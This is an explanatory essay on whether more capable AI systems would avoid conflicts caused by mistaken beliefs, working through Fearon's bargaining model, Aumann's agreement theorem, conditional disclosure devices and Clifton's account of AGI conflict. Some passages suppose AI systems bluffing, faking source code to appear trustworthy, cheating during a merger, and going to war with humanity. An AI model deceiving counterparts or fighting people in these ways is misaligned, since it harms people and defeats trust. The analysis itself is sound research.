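# Does greater AI capability remove conflict caused by misperception?

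## How mistaken beliefs lead to costly conflict

Misperception-driven conflict is costly conflict that would not have happened if both sides had held accurate beliefs about each other and about how the conflict would go. Historians and political scientists have studied it mainly in wars between states, where a government overrates its own army or underrates a rival's willingness to fight. It now matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems may come to advise governments and firms in disputes, or to bargain and act in them directly. Some writers expect that sufficiently capable systems will never fight by mistake, while others expect mistakes to persist however capable the systems become. Capability means how well a system reasons, predicts and acts across tasks, which is separate from its goals.

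A war can be full of misperceptions without being misperception-driven. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) uses the word broadly, to include inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. Many of these preceded both world wars, but he doubts that they mattered equally. Before the Second World War, Britain and France misread Hitler and he misread them, but Jervis thinks that accurate beliefs would only have changed the timing, because Britain and France would have fought earlier, while the balance favoured them. He suspects that the misreadings of intentions in July 1914 were not crucial either, since Germany would probably have fought even knowing that it faced Britain, France and Russia together. But all the participants expected a short war, and he argues that the German, Austrian and Russian emperors would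 have preferred concessions to a general war if they had known what was coming. On his reading, then, the First World War was misperception-driven and the Second was not, though he adds that hypothetical questions of this kind do not permit conclusive answers.

### Wrong beliefs, unlucky beliefs and missing information

An inaccurate belief can come about in three quite different ways.

A belief may be wrong in the sense that the available evidence does not support it. For example, a general staff might have reliable reports that a rival has doubled its artillery but ignore them when planning.

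A calibrated forecaster can still be wrong about a particular event. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about nine in ten of the events given a 90 percent chance occur. About one in ten does not, and a government that was counting on it may find itself at war. As Jervis points out, one such failure does not show that the judgment was bad. Only a large number of cases could show that, and statesmen rarely face the same situation twice.

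A side may also hold a mistaken belief that is as good as the available evidence allows, because the other side knows a fact that would change it. Facts that one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not are called private information.

The definition of misperception-driven conflict covers all three, because it measures beliefs against the truth and not against the evidence. Jervis similarly distinguishes between judging perceptions by their outcome and judging them by the process that produced them. The two standards often give different results. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the status quo. He was right, but Jervis is not sure that he reasoned better, or from more evidence, than the officials who disagreed with him.

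A more capable AI reasons better, which corrects beliefs that the evidence already contradicts. But an event with a one-in-ten chance still happens one time in ten, and better reasoning can uncover a rival's secret only if the secret has left evidence.

### Why rational sides should settle

Fighting destroys things that both sides value. If they know this beforehand, they can agree on roughly the division that a war would produce and keep what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway.

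Two sides, A and B, dispute 100 units of something divisible, such as territory or money. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and war would cost each side 10 units. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A does better with any peaceful share above 50, and B does better with any deal that gives A less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting, and these deals make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B (as fractions of what is at stake), the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

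Fearon needs three assumptions for this, none of which he considers demanding: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide the stakes finely, if necessary by adding money or concessions on other issues. He accepts that a truly indivisible prize could make war rational, but finds this explanation less compelling because most disputes have many dimensions and allow side payments.

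Disagreement about strength can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts its own chance at 0.7. B now expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and A expects 50, so together they demand 110 out of 100 and no division satisfies both. Milder optimism can still leave room for a deal. If B puts its chance at 0.5, it demands only 40, so any division that gives A between 50 and 60 satisfies both. Over-optimism rules out every deal only when the two sides' expected winnings, before subtracting the costs of war, add up to more than the total at stake plus those combined costs.

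Following the economist John Harsanyi, Fearon writes that if two sides have the same information, "truly rational agents should reason to the same conclusions" about how likely an uncertain outcome is. Their estimates should conflict "only if the agents have different (and so necessarily private) information." Fearon finds it entirely plausible that war is complicated and that analysts may read the same facts differently. But he classes this as bounded rationality, meaning a limit on the ability to reason, so it does not explain how fully rational sides could disagree.

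### Common priors and common knowledge

The claim about identical information rests on the common prior assumption that agents differ in belief only because they have seen different evidence. *Fundamental Agreement*, a paper on the assumption's foundations, calls the idea behind it the "Harsanyi Doctrine" and describes it as central to game theory and the economics of information. It is still an assumption rather than a finding, and Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists readily let people differ in their tastes but not in their starting probabilities.

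Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing a fact. Everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this privately and think that nobody else does. If one student announces it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and that the others are aware of this too. This changes what the students can expect of one another.

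Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. They need not have seen the same evidence or shared any of it. The logic is that a rival's confidence is evidence, so a general who learns that an equally rational opponent expects to win should ask what the opponent knows. But common knowledge is a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two sides can go on disagreeing if each knows the other's estimate but doesn't also know that the other knows theirs, and so on.

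Fearon's explanation of war begins with the reasons rational adversaries do not pool what they know, or even announce their estimates honestly. Doing either would seem to remove the disagreement that blocks a settlement.

### War without any error of reasoning

In this version of the 100-unit example, both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and A's cost of war is 10. The only uncertainty is B's cost of war, which is equally likely to be 5 or 30, and only B knows which. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

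If war costs B 5, B expects 35 from fighting and will accept a demand of up to 65. If war costs B 30, it expects 10 and will accept a demand of up to 90. (At exactly these limits B is indifferent, and by the usual convention we assume it accepts. Lowering either demand by one unit would make B prefer to accept, and the argument would be the same.) A therefore needs to consider only two demands, 65 and 90.

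| A's demand | If B's cost is 5 | If B's cost is 30 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 | 65 |
| 90 | B fights, A expects 50 | B accepts, A gets 90 | 70 |

A rationally demands 90, and war follows half the time. A has made no mistake, since its belief about B is perfectly calibrated, it agrees with B about who would win, and it has chosen the better of its options. The war is still misperception-driven, because if A had known that B's cost was 5, it would have demanded 65, B would have accepted, and the two sides would have avoided losing a combined 15 units.

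The result also holds without even odds, since A does better by demanding 90 whenever the chance that B's cost is high exceeds 37.5 percent. A's own cost of fighting can restrain it. At even odds, the gamble is no longer worthwhile once that cost passes 20. Fearon proves a general version in which B's cost can take any value from a continuous range. Under fairly mild conditions on that range, A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough.

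Why does A not simply ask? Suppose that A believed whatever B said about its cost. A B with a cost of 30 could then claim a cost of 5, face a demand of 65, and keep 35 units where honesty would have left it 10. Both kinds of B would make the same claim, so A learns nothing from hearing it. Fearon shows that in this game free announcements leave both A's demand and the overall risk of war where they were. (The proof covers the case in which A does not randomise between demands.)

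A statement can be more convincing if making it involves a sacrifice or risk that a less resolved side would not accept, such as mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation in public. But these actions persuade largely because they create a real danger of war, so a rational side may accept that danger in order to be believed.

The July crisis of 1914 followed this pattern. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had already discounted such a warning. They knew that Russia had a reason to sound resolute whether or not it was, and three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that some "blustering" was certain to come from St Petersburg. The German chancellor, in turn, hid how far he supported Austria's plans, partly so that Germany would not look like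 the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

Before the war of 1904, Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Together, these estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more about the quality of its own reformed army. According to Fearon, Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to do the same. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own troops, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

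The first of Fearon's two mechanisms is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. He notes that economists of law had given a similar explanation of why parties take costly lawsuits to trial. He also acknowledges a weakness in his account. If secret military information often caused disagreements over strength, leaders who met an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should have lowered their own estimate of winning. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He therefore allows that bounded rationality may explain more of these disagreements than secrets do. This is one scholar's reading of the diplomatic record, but it matters for what AI could change, because greater capability affects limits of reasoning directly and secrets only indirectly.

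### When accurate beliefs are not enough

Fearon's other mechanism is the inability to make credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others can verify will be carried out. Without them, two sides may fight even if they know everything about each other.

A two-period simplification of his model of preventive war shows how. A and B divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3, but A is growing stronger and would win next year with probability 0.8. The winner of a war this year takes all 200 units, and each side loses 10 by fighting. B can therefore expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from attacking now, and A can expect 50. These add up to only 180 of the 200 units, so both would prefer some deals to war. But next year A will be strong enough to push B down to what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Even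 if A gives up everything this year, B ends with only 110, so B attacks. A would be willing to promise B at least 30 next year, but nobody can hold A to that promise.

An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. If A wins the original dispute with probability 0.75 when it attacks and 0.5 when B does, A needs at least 65 to leave B alone and B needs at least 40 to leave A alone. Together they need 105, which is more than the 100 available.

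Neither war involves a false belief, so more accurate estimates would not prevent them. In practice, the two mechanisms mix. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. He thinks it more plausible that this advantage narrows the bargaining range, leaving less room for error. He argues that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914 made them more willing to take a risk, which their misreading of Russia and Britain then turned into war.

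The dispute over capable AI systems is about the conflicts that better beliefs would have prevented. It turns on how these sources of error change as capability rises:

- flaws in a system's own knowledge and reasoning, poor calibration among them
- the difficulty of predicting a counterpart as capable as oneself
- the lack of common knowledge between sides that need to coordinate
- concealment and bluff
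- adversarial inputs, which an opponent builds to make a system perceive or decide wrongly
- situations without precedent, and capabilities that nobody has tested
- organisations that hold the right information and fail to use it
- counterparts that reason in alien ways, and correlated error, meaning mistakes that several systems make together more often than independent mistakes would coincide
- decision tempo, the number of consequential decisions made per unit of time

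## The case that highly capable agents would not fight by mistake

The most optimistic view is that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. On this view, war only happens when two agents expect different outcomes, so at least one of them holds a wrong belief and will suffer for it. Agents that reasoned well enough would agree about how a war would go and divide the resources accordingly.

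Proponents use "sufficiently rational" to describe an agent closer to a mathematical ideal than to any human. They concede that bargaining between AI systems is a hard, mostly unsolved problem and will probably involve plenty of deception. But they expect superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people) to find a way to avoid war, even if nobody can describe it yet, because avoiding war is in both sides' interest.

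The argument has four premises:

- Capable agents estimate accurately.
- They can share their evidence.
- Agents that share their evidence agree about how a war would go.
- Agents that agree can reach a settlement and keep it.

The argument depends less on accurate estimation than it seems to, and mostly on its other premises. In the earlier example where only B knew how much fighting would harm it, a perfectly calibrated A still ended up at war half the time.

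### Why rational agents should agree

The main support for expecting agreement is Aumann's theorem that two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that their probabilities for an event differ. Suppose it is common knowledge that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while B puts A's chance at 0.3. Then there is a set of possible situations such that both sides know they are in it, and in every one of them A's estimate is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. A's private information splits this set into groups of situations that A cannot tell apart. A's chance of winning averages 0.6 within each group, so it averages 0.6 over the whole set. B's information splits the same set differently, but A's chance averages 0.3 within each of B's groups, so it must also average 0.3 over the whole set. This is a contradiction, because both averages are taken over the same set with the same prior and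 so must be equal.

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay apply this kind of reasoning to the decision to fight. They begin with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. Alice might want to play with a 4, since it beats a random roll more often than it loses. But Bob would stay out with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, her 4 can only tie or lose. Bob can work this out too, so he also stays out with a 4. A 5 then can't beat any number the other player would bet on, so neither plays with a 5. Two players with 6s would only tie and pay the fee, so neither player agrees to bet on any roll.

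In their model of war, fighting happens only if both sides stand firm, and either side can choose a negotiated settlement instead. Suppose that war nevertheless breaks out in some set of situations. A stands firm only if its expected chance of winning is at least as large as its expected share of the settlement plus its cost of war. Averaging over A's groups, as in Aumann's proof, shows that this also holds for the set as a whole. The same is true of B, and adding the two conditions gives:

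A's chance + B's chance ≥ A's share + B's share + both costs of war

The chances and the shares each add up to 1, so the costs of war would have to be zero or less. Since war is costly, no such set exists. The proof assumes a common prior and common knowledge that war is coming, but it places almost no limits on how the settlement depends on the facts.

The result also does not require especially clever agents. Fey and Ramsay show that it holds even when leaders ignore bad news or fail to notice what the absence of a report implies. But sufficiently different priors can still cause war, even between perfect reasoners, and it isn't obvious that two separately built AI systems would come to share a prior just by becoming more capable.

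### When either side can attack

A government that wants a war does not usually need its opponent's consent. The prediction of peace may therefore come entirely from the assumption that either side can stop a war by choosing to negotiate, as Slantchev and Tarar argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011).

Fey and Ramsay give an example in which neither side has any secrets. Each side has an even chance of winning a war over 100 units and loses 25 units by fighting, whether or not it wins, so each expects 25 from war. The available settlement gives A 80 and B 20. B would rather fight, but in the model A can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate. The two sides already agree on the odds, so there is no disagreement for rational inference to remove.

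In the models that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, A makes an offer and B can reject it and attack. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. B's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 percent. A considers these equally likely, and only B knows which is true. B will therefore accept at least 15 if weak, 40 if middling and 65 if strong.

| A's offer to B | Weak B | Middling B | Strong B | A's average |
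|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | accepts, A keeps 85 | fights, A expects 40 | fights, A expects 15 | 46.7 |
| 40 | accepts, A keeps 60 | accepts, A keeps 60 | fights, A expects 15 | 45 |
| 65 | accepts, A keeps 35 | accepts, A keeps 35 | accepts, A keeps 35 | 35 |

A's best offer is 15, which leads to war two times in three.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected that in models like this one, A learns from a rejection that B is stronger than it hoped and may want to offer more, but the rules of the game don't allow it. They suggested that with a hotline, one side would always call and avoid the war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the call might not help. If A unexpectedly got one more final offer after B turned down 15, it would know that B was middling or strong. Offering 40 would then give A an average of 37.5, while the safe offer of 65 would give it 35. A would take the risk again, and a strong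 B would fight. Letting A reopen talks after every rejection isn't a sensible fix either, because when A already prefers the status quo to war, it can keep talking forever, so B never gets any concession and can never attack.

They also explain why the logic of the dice game does not carry over to a crisis. A player who agrees to bet reveals that they expect to win, because a player with a bad roll gains nothing by agreeing. But a weak state can gain by looking ready to fight, since its opponent may back down. Standing firm is therefore much weaker evidence of strength than accepting a bet. They conclude that Aumann's theorem has no implications for this explanation of war. That seems slightly too strong to me, since the theorem still holds whenever its conditions do. But one of those conditions is that the estimates are common knowledge, and bluffing makes that hard to achieve.

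Fey and Ramsay stood by their theorem in a 2011 draft reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. They describe their original model as a thought experiment for isolating one cause of war, not a realistic picture of a crisis. They also object that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's model has private information, and that the other side is optimistic about its offer, not about the war.

But in a model where either side can start a war alone, rational states can fight even if both are pessimistic. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example in which two countries can each keep 50 units or attack. Each has a one-in-three chance of a hidden vulnerability. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65 percent of the time, and every other match is even. If each side loses 10 units by fighting, a sound country expects only 45 from fighting an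 average opponent, so it would rather keep its 50.

Yet the game has an equilibrium in which every sound country attacks, meaning that no country could do better by changing only its own strategy. A sound country's choice matters only if its opponent holds back, and in this equilibrium only vulnerable countries hold back. Attacking one of them is worth 55. Two sound countries therefore end up in a war that both would have avoided if each had known that the other was sound. The game also has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, and rationality alone does not determine which one the countries will play.

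Both pairs of scholars find that private information can lead rational agents with a common prior to war when one side can attack without the other's consent, though they still disagree about whether to call the cause mutual optimism. To rule out such wars, capable agents would have to address the private information itself.

### Replacing the war with something cheaper

Proponents of the no-war view have suggested several ways to do this:

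- The two sides could simulate the war, or fight a real one over a tiny part of the disputed resources, and treat the result as binding.
- They could hold a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning.
- They could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both sides have agreed to reveal.
- They could merge. The two systems would bargain over the design of a joint successor, build it where both can watch, gradually hand over their resources and then shut down. The successor would pursue a weighted combination of their goals.

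Unlike a lottery, a simulated war doesn't require the two sides to agree on the odds. In the earlier example, A gave itself a 60 percent chance of winning and B gave itself 70 percent, so no division of the 100 units satisfied both. But if each side trusts the simulation to go as the real war would, A expects 60 units from the simulation and 50 from fighting, while B expects 70 from the simulation and 60 from fighting, so both would accept. Making the simulation faithful is difficult because it has to include each side's secret strengths.

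Merging also creates an obvious opportunity to cheat at the moment when both original systems shut down. Proponents answer that the process could make any departure from the plan help the other side, but this states what the process must do without explaining how. Another problem is that if a system that can do more damage gets more weight in the successor, each has a reason to build weapons before the talks begin. Proponents reply that both can predict how an arms race would go and bargain on that basis without running it, which again assumes that they can predict it and agree.

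Secrets complicate all of these schemes. Suppose A claims to have a hidden military advantage and B asks for proof. If showing the proof would destroy the advantage, A could let B check it only if B first commits to giving A a larger share should the claim be true. Critics point out that merely learning that the advantage exists could help B counter it. The advantage might even be a way of cheating on commitments.

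### Conditional disclosure

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove when an exchange of this kind can work. In their example, country 1 offers to divide a territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing the army would discover the weak point too, and country 1 could profit from a sneak attack on it. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess where to attack, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

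Being able to prove one's strength often prevents this sort of conflict. Strong countries show their strength, so a country that refuses reveals that it is weak. But here even a strong country 2 may refuse, because an inspection would expose it to attack. If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to have a strong army, it makes a low offer, and country 2 goes to war if it is strong.

Conditional disclosure means revealing private information only if the other side has committed not to exploit it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other side's device. If the two devices match, each reveals its side's private information and carries out the agreed plan. If they don't match, a device reveals nothing to the side that departed from the plan and punishes that side as severely as it can. Country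 2 could then admit the inspectors knowing that country 1 had already committed to making a fair offer and not exploiting the weak point.

They prove that these devices can sustain any achievable outcome in equilibrium, as long as each side expects at least as much as it could get under punishment. This includes efficient outcomes, where no alternative would make one side better off without making another worse off. The proof relies on several assumptions:

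- The sides share a common prior about what each other's secrets might be.
- A side can stay silent but cannot fake a disclosure.
- Each device can respond to the other side's device, and neither side can override its own device later.

Requiring identical programs would be fragile, since programs with different code might behave the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that checks what its counterpart would do by running it. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without a further check. This makes them slightly exploitable. If that probability is 1 percent, a cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff available in the game.

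Capable agents could sustain an efficient equilibrium, but the theorem does not imply that they will reach one. Wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria, provided that each side does at least as well as it would under punishment. There are also usually many efficient outcomes. In the first 100-unit example, every division that gave A between 50 and 70 avoided war. If A programs its device to accept no less than 68 and B programs its own to concede no more than 52, the devices don't match and may punish each other, even though both sides want peace and neither has a false belief about the war.

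DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem of choosing between equilibria. They add that AI systems from different developers may have incompatible devices, or commitments encoded in neural networks that other systems cannot interpret. They think neither current AI systems nor human institutions are as transparent or as able to make commitments as the theorem assumes, and they present the theorem as an ideal standard for future work.

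### A lottery that nobody can enforce

Suppose now that two sides, A and B, have no secrets and agree about how a war would go. A would win with probability 0.9, and war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking the prize on nine of the faces. But unless something stopped it, A could attack anyway after losing the roll. It would then still have a 0.9 chance of winning the war, so its total chance of getting the prize would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

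If the prize is worth $50 trillion to each side, their expected gains in trillions of dollars are:

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 44 | 4 |
| A lottery that both must honour | 45 | 5 |
| A lottery that A can ignore | 49.4 | 0.4 |

B would rather fight now than accept a lottery whose result A can ignore, because B correctly predicts what A would do after losing. Making B's predictions more accurate would therefore not help. Paying B to give up peacefully has the same flaw, since A could take over and then confiscate the payment.

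Dividing the prize is more stable than holding a lottery for it. Suppose A holds $45 trillion and B holds $5 trillion, and a new war would put all $50 trillion at stake. A would expect only $44 trillion from attacking, so it has no reason to break the deal. If A had lost a lottery instead, it would have nothing left to lose by attacking. But the division is stable only while the balance of power stays the same. If the deal transfers territory or computing hardware that makes A stronger, or if A is growing stronger anyway, B faces the problem in Fearon's model of preventive war.

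The calculation also treats each side as a single agent. A government may start a war that is wasteful for its country if the leaders get the gains and the population suffers the losses, and an AI system made up of many parts might have the same problem.

The no-war claim therefore requires credible commitment as well as accurate beliefs. Some proponents count the ability to make binding commitments as part of being sufficiently rational. That makes the claim much easier to defend, but leaves open whether AI systems would gain this ability by becoming more capable. Programs may have an advantage over people because others can copy and inspect them, but a system that can prove it will cooperate may also be able to fake the proof. People often rely on courts and enforceable property rights to make their commitments credible, and greater intelligence does not by itself create an equivalent for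 AI systems.

An inability to make credible commitments can also cause misperception. If country 1 cannot commit to not exploiting a weak point that inspectors might reveal, country 2 has good reason to turn the inspectors away. Country 1 must then guess how strong country 2 is, however well it reasons.

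## The case that error persists however capable the agents become

One argument is that error about a rival depends on relative capability, so it need not fall when two AI systems improve together. Each can reason better about the other, but each also faces an opponent with more strategies and better ways of hiding them. By contrast, better computers improve weather forecasts partly because the atmosphere does not become more complicated as the computers improve.

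*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that an agent can't fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that advanced AI systems might overcome the cooperation problems that people have and then face more complex ones of their own, just as adults may be able to stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

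This doesn't yet show that capable systems would misjudge a war. To find a settlement, A needs to know the odds of winning and roughly how much each side would lose by fighting, but it doesn't need to predict B's every move. Two equally strong chess players can't foresee each other's moves, yet both can tell from past results that they are evenly matched. Rival AI systems might have no past results, though, and each might gain by misleading the other about its strength. The sceptics therefore need to explain why estimates of strength and resolve in particular would stay poor.

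### How expected-utility maximizers end up in conflict

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, offers a list of the possible causes. The essay belongs to a 2022 series with Martin and DiGiovanni about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. Conflict counts as costly if every side would have preferred some other outcome. The agents maximize expected utility, which means that each picks whatever gives the best average result by its own goals and beliefs. Clifton argues that such agents can end up in costly conflict in three main ways:

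- One side has private information and can't disclose it, or has a reason not to.
- The sides can't credibly commit to a peaceful settlement.
- The sides miscoordinate. For example, two drivers head towards each other, and each keeps going because it thinks the other will probably swerve.

Fearon's account already includes private information and commitment problems, but it assumes that sides with an efficient equilibrium available will find it. Clifton drops that assumption and adds miscoordination as a cause of conflict, because an agent can maximize expected utility and still be wrong about which strategy its counterpart has chosen. Conflicts from private information and miscoordination usually involve misperception, while commitment can fail without any false belief.

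The argument that the list is complete starts with agents that have no private information. If they can make conditional commitments and randomize together, they can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, they must be unable to commit, or be fighting over something they can neither divide nor allocate by lottery. Private information is another possible cause. Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, the agents may settle into a worse one or fail to reach any equilibrium. Clifton presents this as an informal argument and sets aside a few cases as implausible, such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it fears its counterpart punishes cooperators.

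The agents' goals also affect how much error it takes to cause conflict. Harming a rival partly makes up for a spiteful agent's own losses, so there are fewer settlements it prefers to fighting, and a smaller error can lead to conflict. Greater capability would not remove the spite. Clifton suggests that training could even produce it if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, because an agent can then gain by giving up some of its own score to lower a rival's.

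### Why they might not disclose or commit

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fail to use conditional disclosure.

Strategic pressure early on may discourage agents from becoming transparent to each other. Suppose two AGIs cannot inspect each other, but each could design a successor that the other could inspect. If the design takes a year, a rival that spends the year acquiring computing hardware instead may gain a decisive lead. Each might then put off the design, even though both would be safer if both went ahead with it.

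Capabilities may also develop in a dangerous order. An early AGI, or a system that falls short of one, might be able to start a destructive conflict before it can build a successor, examine an opponent's inner workings or reflect on its own reasoning well enough to anticipate conflicts. Until it gained those abilities, it might handle secrets and commitments little better than people do.

Finally, there may be computational limits that no agent can overcome. A very complex civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that nobody could summarize them, and the only way to discover it would be to run computationally intensive simulations of what the civilization would do in different situations. A counterpart might also struggle to verify that the private information it received was genuine.

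Of the three arguments, the computational one alone applies to agents of unlimited capability, and Clifton says only that computational limits may exist. The other two arguments apply during a period of development, and a war could still happen in that time.

### When a small improvement makes conflict worse

Clifton argues that not every gain in honesty or trustworthiness makes peace more likely, because more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats.

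Suppose A wants a single concession worth 20 units to each side, and commits to attacking B unless B grants it. If A attacks, A would lose 10 units, and B would lose 60 if it is vulnerable or 15 if it is tough. B is equally likely to be vulnerable or tough, and A can't tell which it is. Both sides know how likely A is to keep its commitment if B refuses.

| Chance that the commitment holds | Vulnerable B | Tough B | A's average gain from threatening | How often A attacks |
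|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | would refuse | would refuse | −2, so A makes no threat | never |
| 50% | concedes | refuses | 7.5 | 1 time in 4 |
| 100% | concedes | refuses | 5 | 1 time in 2 |

With weak commitments there is no violence, because A has nothing to gain by threatening B. Stronger commitments make threats profitable, and A sometimes attacks a B that it would have left alone had it known B was tough. If B could also prove how much harm it would suffer, a tough B would do so, A would threaten only a vulnerable B, and the vulnerable B would concede. There would be no attacks, although A would still extort the vulnerable B. So perfect commitment and disclosure together can prevent violence that better commitment alone creates.

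This example shows only that the effect is possible. Clifton cites internal game-theoretic work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, as evidence that it occurs in richer models.

Better disclosure can backfire too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games, adding a well-informed AI lowers a defender's average payoff. For example, an attacker that doesn't know whether a defender is strong or weak might play safe with a minor attack that does 10 units of damage. If the defender then gets an AI that can prove when the defender is strong, the attacker stays away from strong defenders. But the attacker can now infer weakness from silence, and it launches a major attack on weak defenders that does 30 units of damage. If strong and weak defenders are equally common, the average loss rises from 10 to 15, even though the attacker no longer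 has any false beliefs. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent, but once the AI knows that the defender is strong, disclosing this prevents an attack.

### Misjudgment between AI systems and people

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that disagreement about who would win is especially likely when one side is human. He gives seven reasons why it would be hard to estimate the strength of AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's. He accepts that this difficulty alone need not cause a war. If both sides think that one of them has anywhere from a 20 to an 80 percent chance of winning, and both put the average at 50 percent, they can settle as though the chance were 50 percent.

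Goldstein therefore adds three reasons to expect the estimates to differ: AI systems and people may analyse the same data differently, each may bluff, and people may be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could be more than obedient tools, so they might treat victory as certain. In a dispute over 100 units where war costs each side 10, people who were certain of winning would demand at least 90. An AI system that thought it had more than a 20 percent chance of winning would then rather fight than accept the remaining 10 or less.

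Some of these reasons apply equally well to two AI systems, while others depend on one side being human.

| Goldstein's reason | Does it apply between two AI systems? |
|---|---|
| Scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) don't translate into odds of winning | Yes |
| The fighting may be digital, with little track record | Yes |
| The two sides have never fought before | Yes, at first |
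| AI systems behave unpredictably outside the conditions of their training | Yes, on both sides |
| People and machines have different strengths and weaknesses | Much less, unless the designs are very different |
| AI systems decide much faster than people | Less, if both are fast |
| AI systems are hard to interpret | Unclear, since another AI might interpret them better than people can |
| The two sides analyse information differently | Less, if their training was similar |
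| People are overconfident | Only if people make the decisions or pass the bias on |
| Each side may bluff | Yes |

Much of what carries over from Goldstein's argument to conflict between AI systems depends on novelty. The novelty would fade as AI systems built up a record of disputes, unless their abilities kept changing and made the record out of date. Goldstein also limits his argument to a middle range of power, because a vastly stronger side has less to lose by fighting. His argument is a good reason to expect misjudgment between people and the first AI systems able to fight them, but it doesn't show that misjudgment would persist between AI systems at every level of capability.

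### Replies to the no-war claim

The no-war claim appeared in the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, and several other commenters rejected it.

One objection was that an agent might send fake source code to prove that it will keep a deal, and the recipient can't be sure the sender really runs that code. Another commenter replied that an agent can't be fooled this way about a system it builds itself, since it can create the system in a test environment and watch how it works. That supports the proposal for two rivals to build a joint successor. But even an agent with the right code may be unable to work out everything the code will do.

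Others doubted that B could safely promise A a larger share if A let B check an advantage that A was afraid to reveal. To prove the promise, B might have to show A the code of its own successor, which could expose B's secrets too. Both sides might then need to disclose everything to a neutral arbiter before bargaining, and a side with a strong hidden advantage might prefer to fight.

A commenter who raised Fearon's work suspected that agents so short of information that they fight instead of bargaining could also fight instead of agreeing to share information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem later answered part of this worry, but only for agents with the right commitment devices.

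The commenter who objected that code can be faked also mentioned a much stronger claim: "Any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other." The commenter used "war" to mean trying to turn the other agent off. The commenter described the claim as "once said once too strongly" and allowed an exception for two copies of the same program, though even they might cheat. Another participant replied that open violence is a risky way to achieve most goals, and that the claim would be sound if it were only that advanced agents compete for resources.

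Distrust alone is not enough to support even the weaker version, because an unreliable deal can still be better than a war. Suppose that A has an even chance of winning 100 units in a war but would lose 10 units by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting would then give it 40 units on average. B offers an even split, but might cheat and leave A with nothing. A should still accept if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 20 percent. If A would lose 30 units by fighting, it should accept if that chance is below 60 percent. For distrust to make all advanced agents fight, it would have to exceed this threshold in every pair, however destructive the war.

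### A dangerous transition

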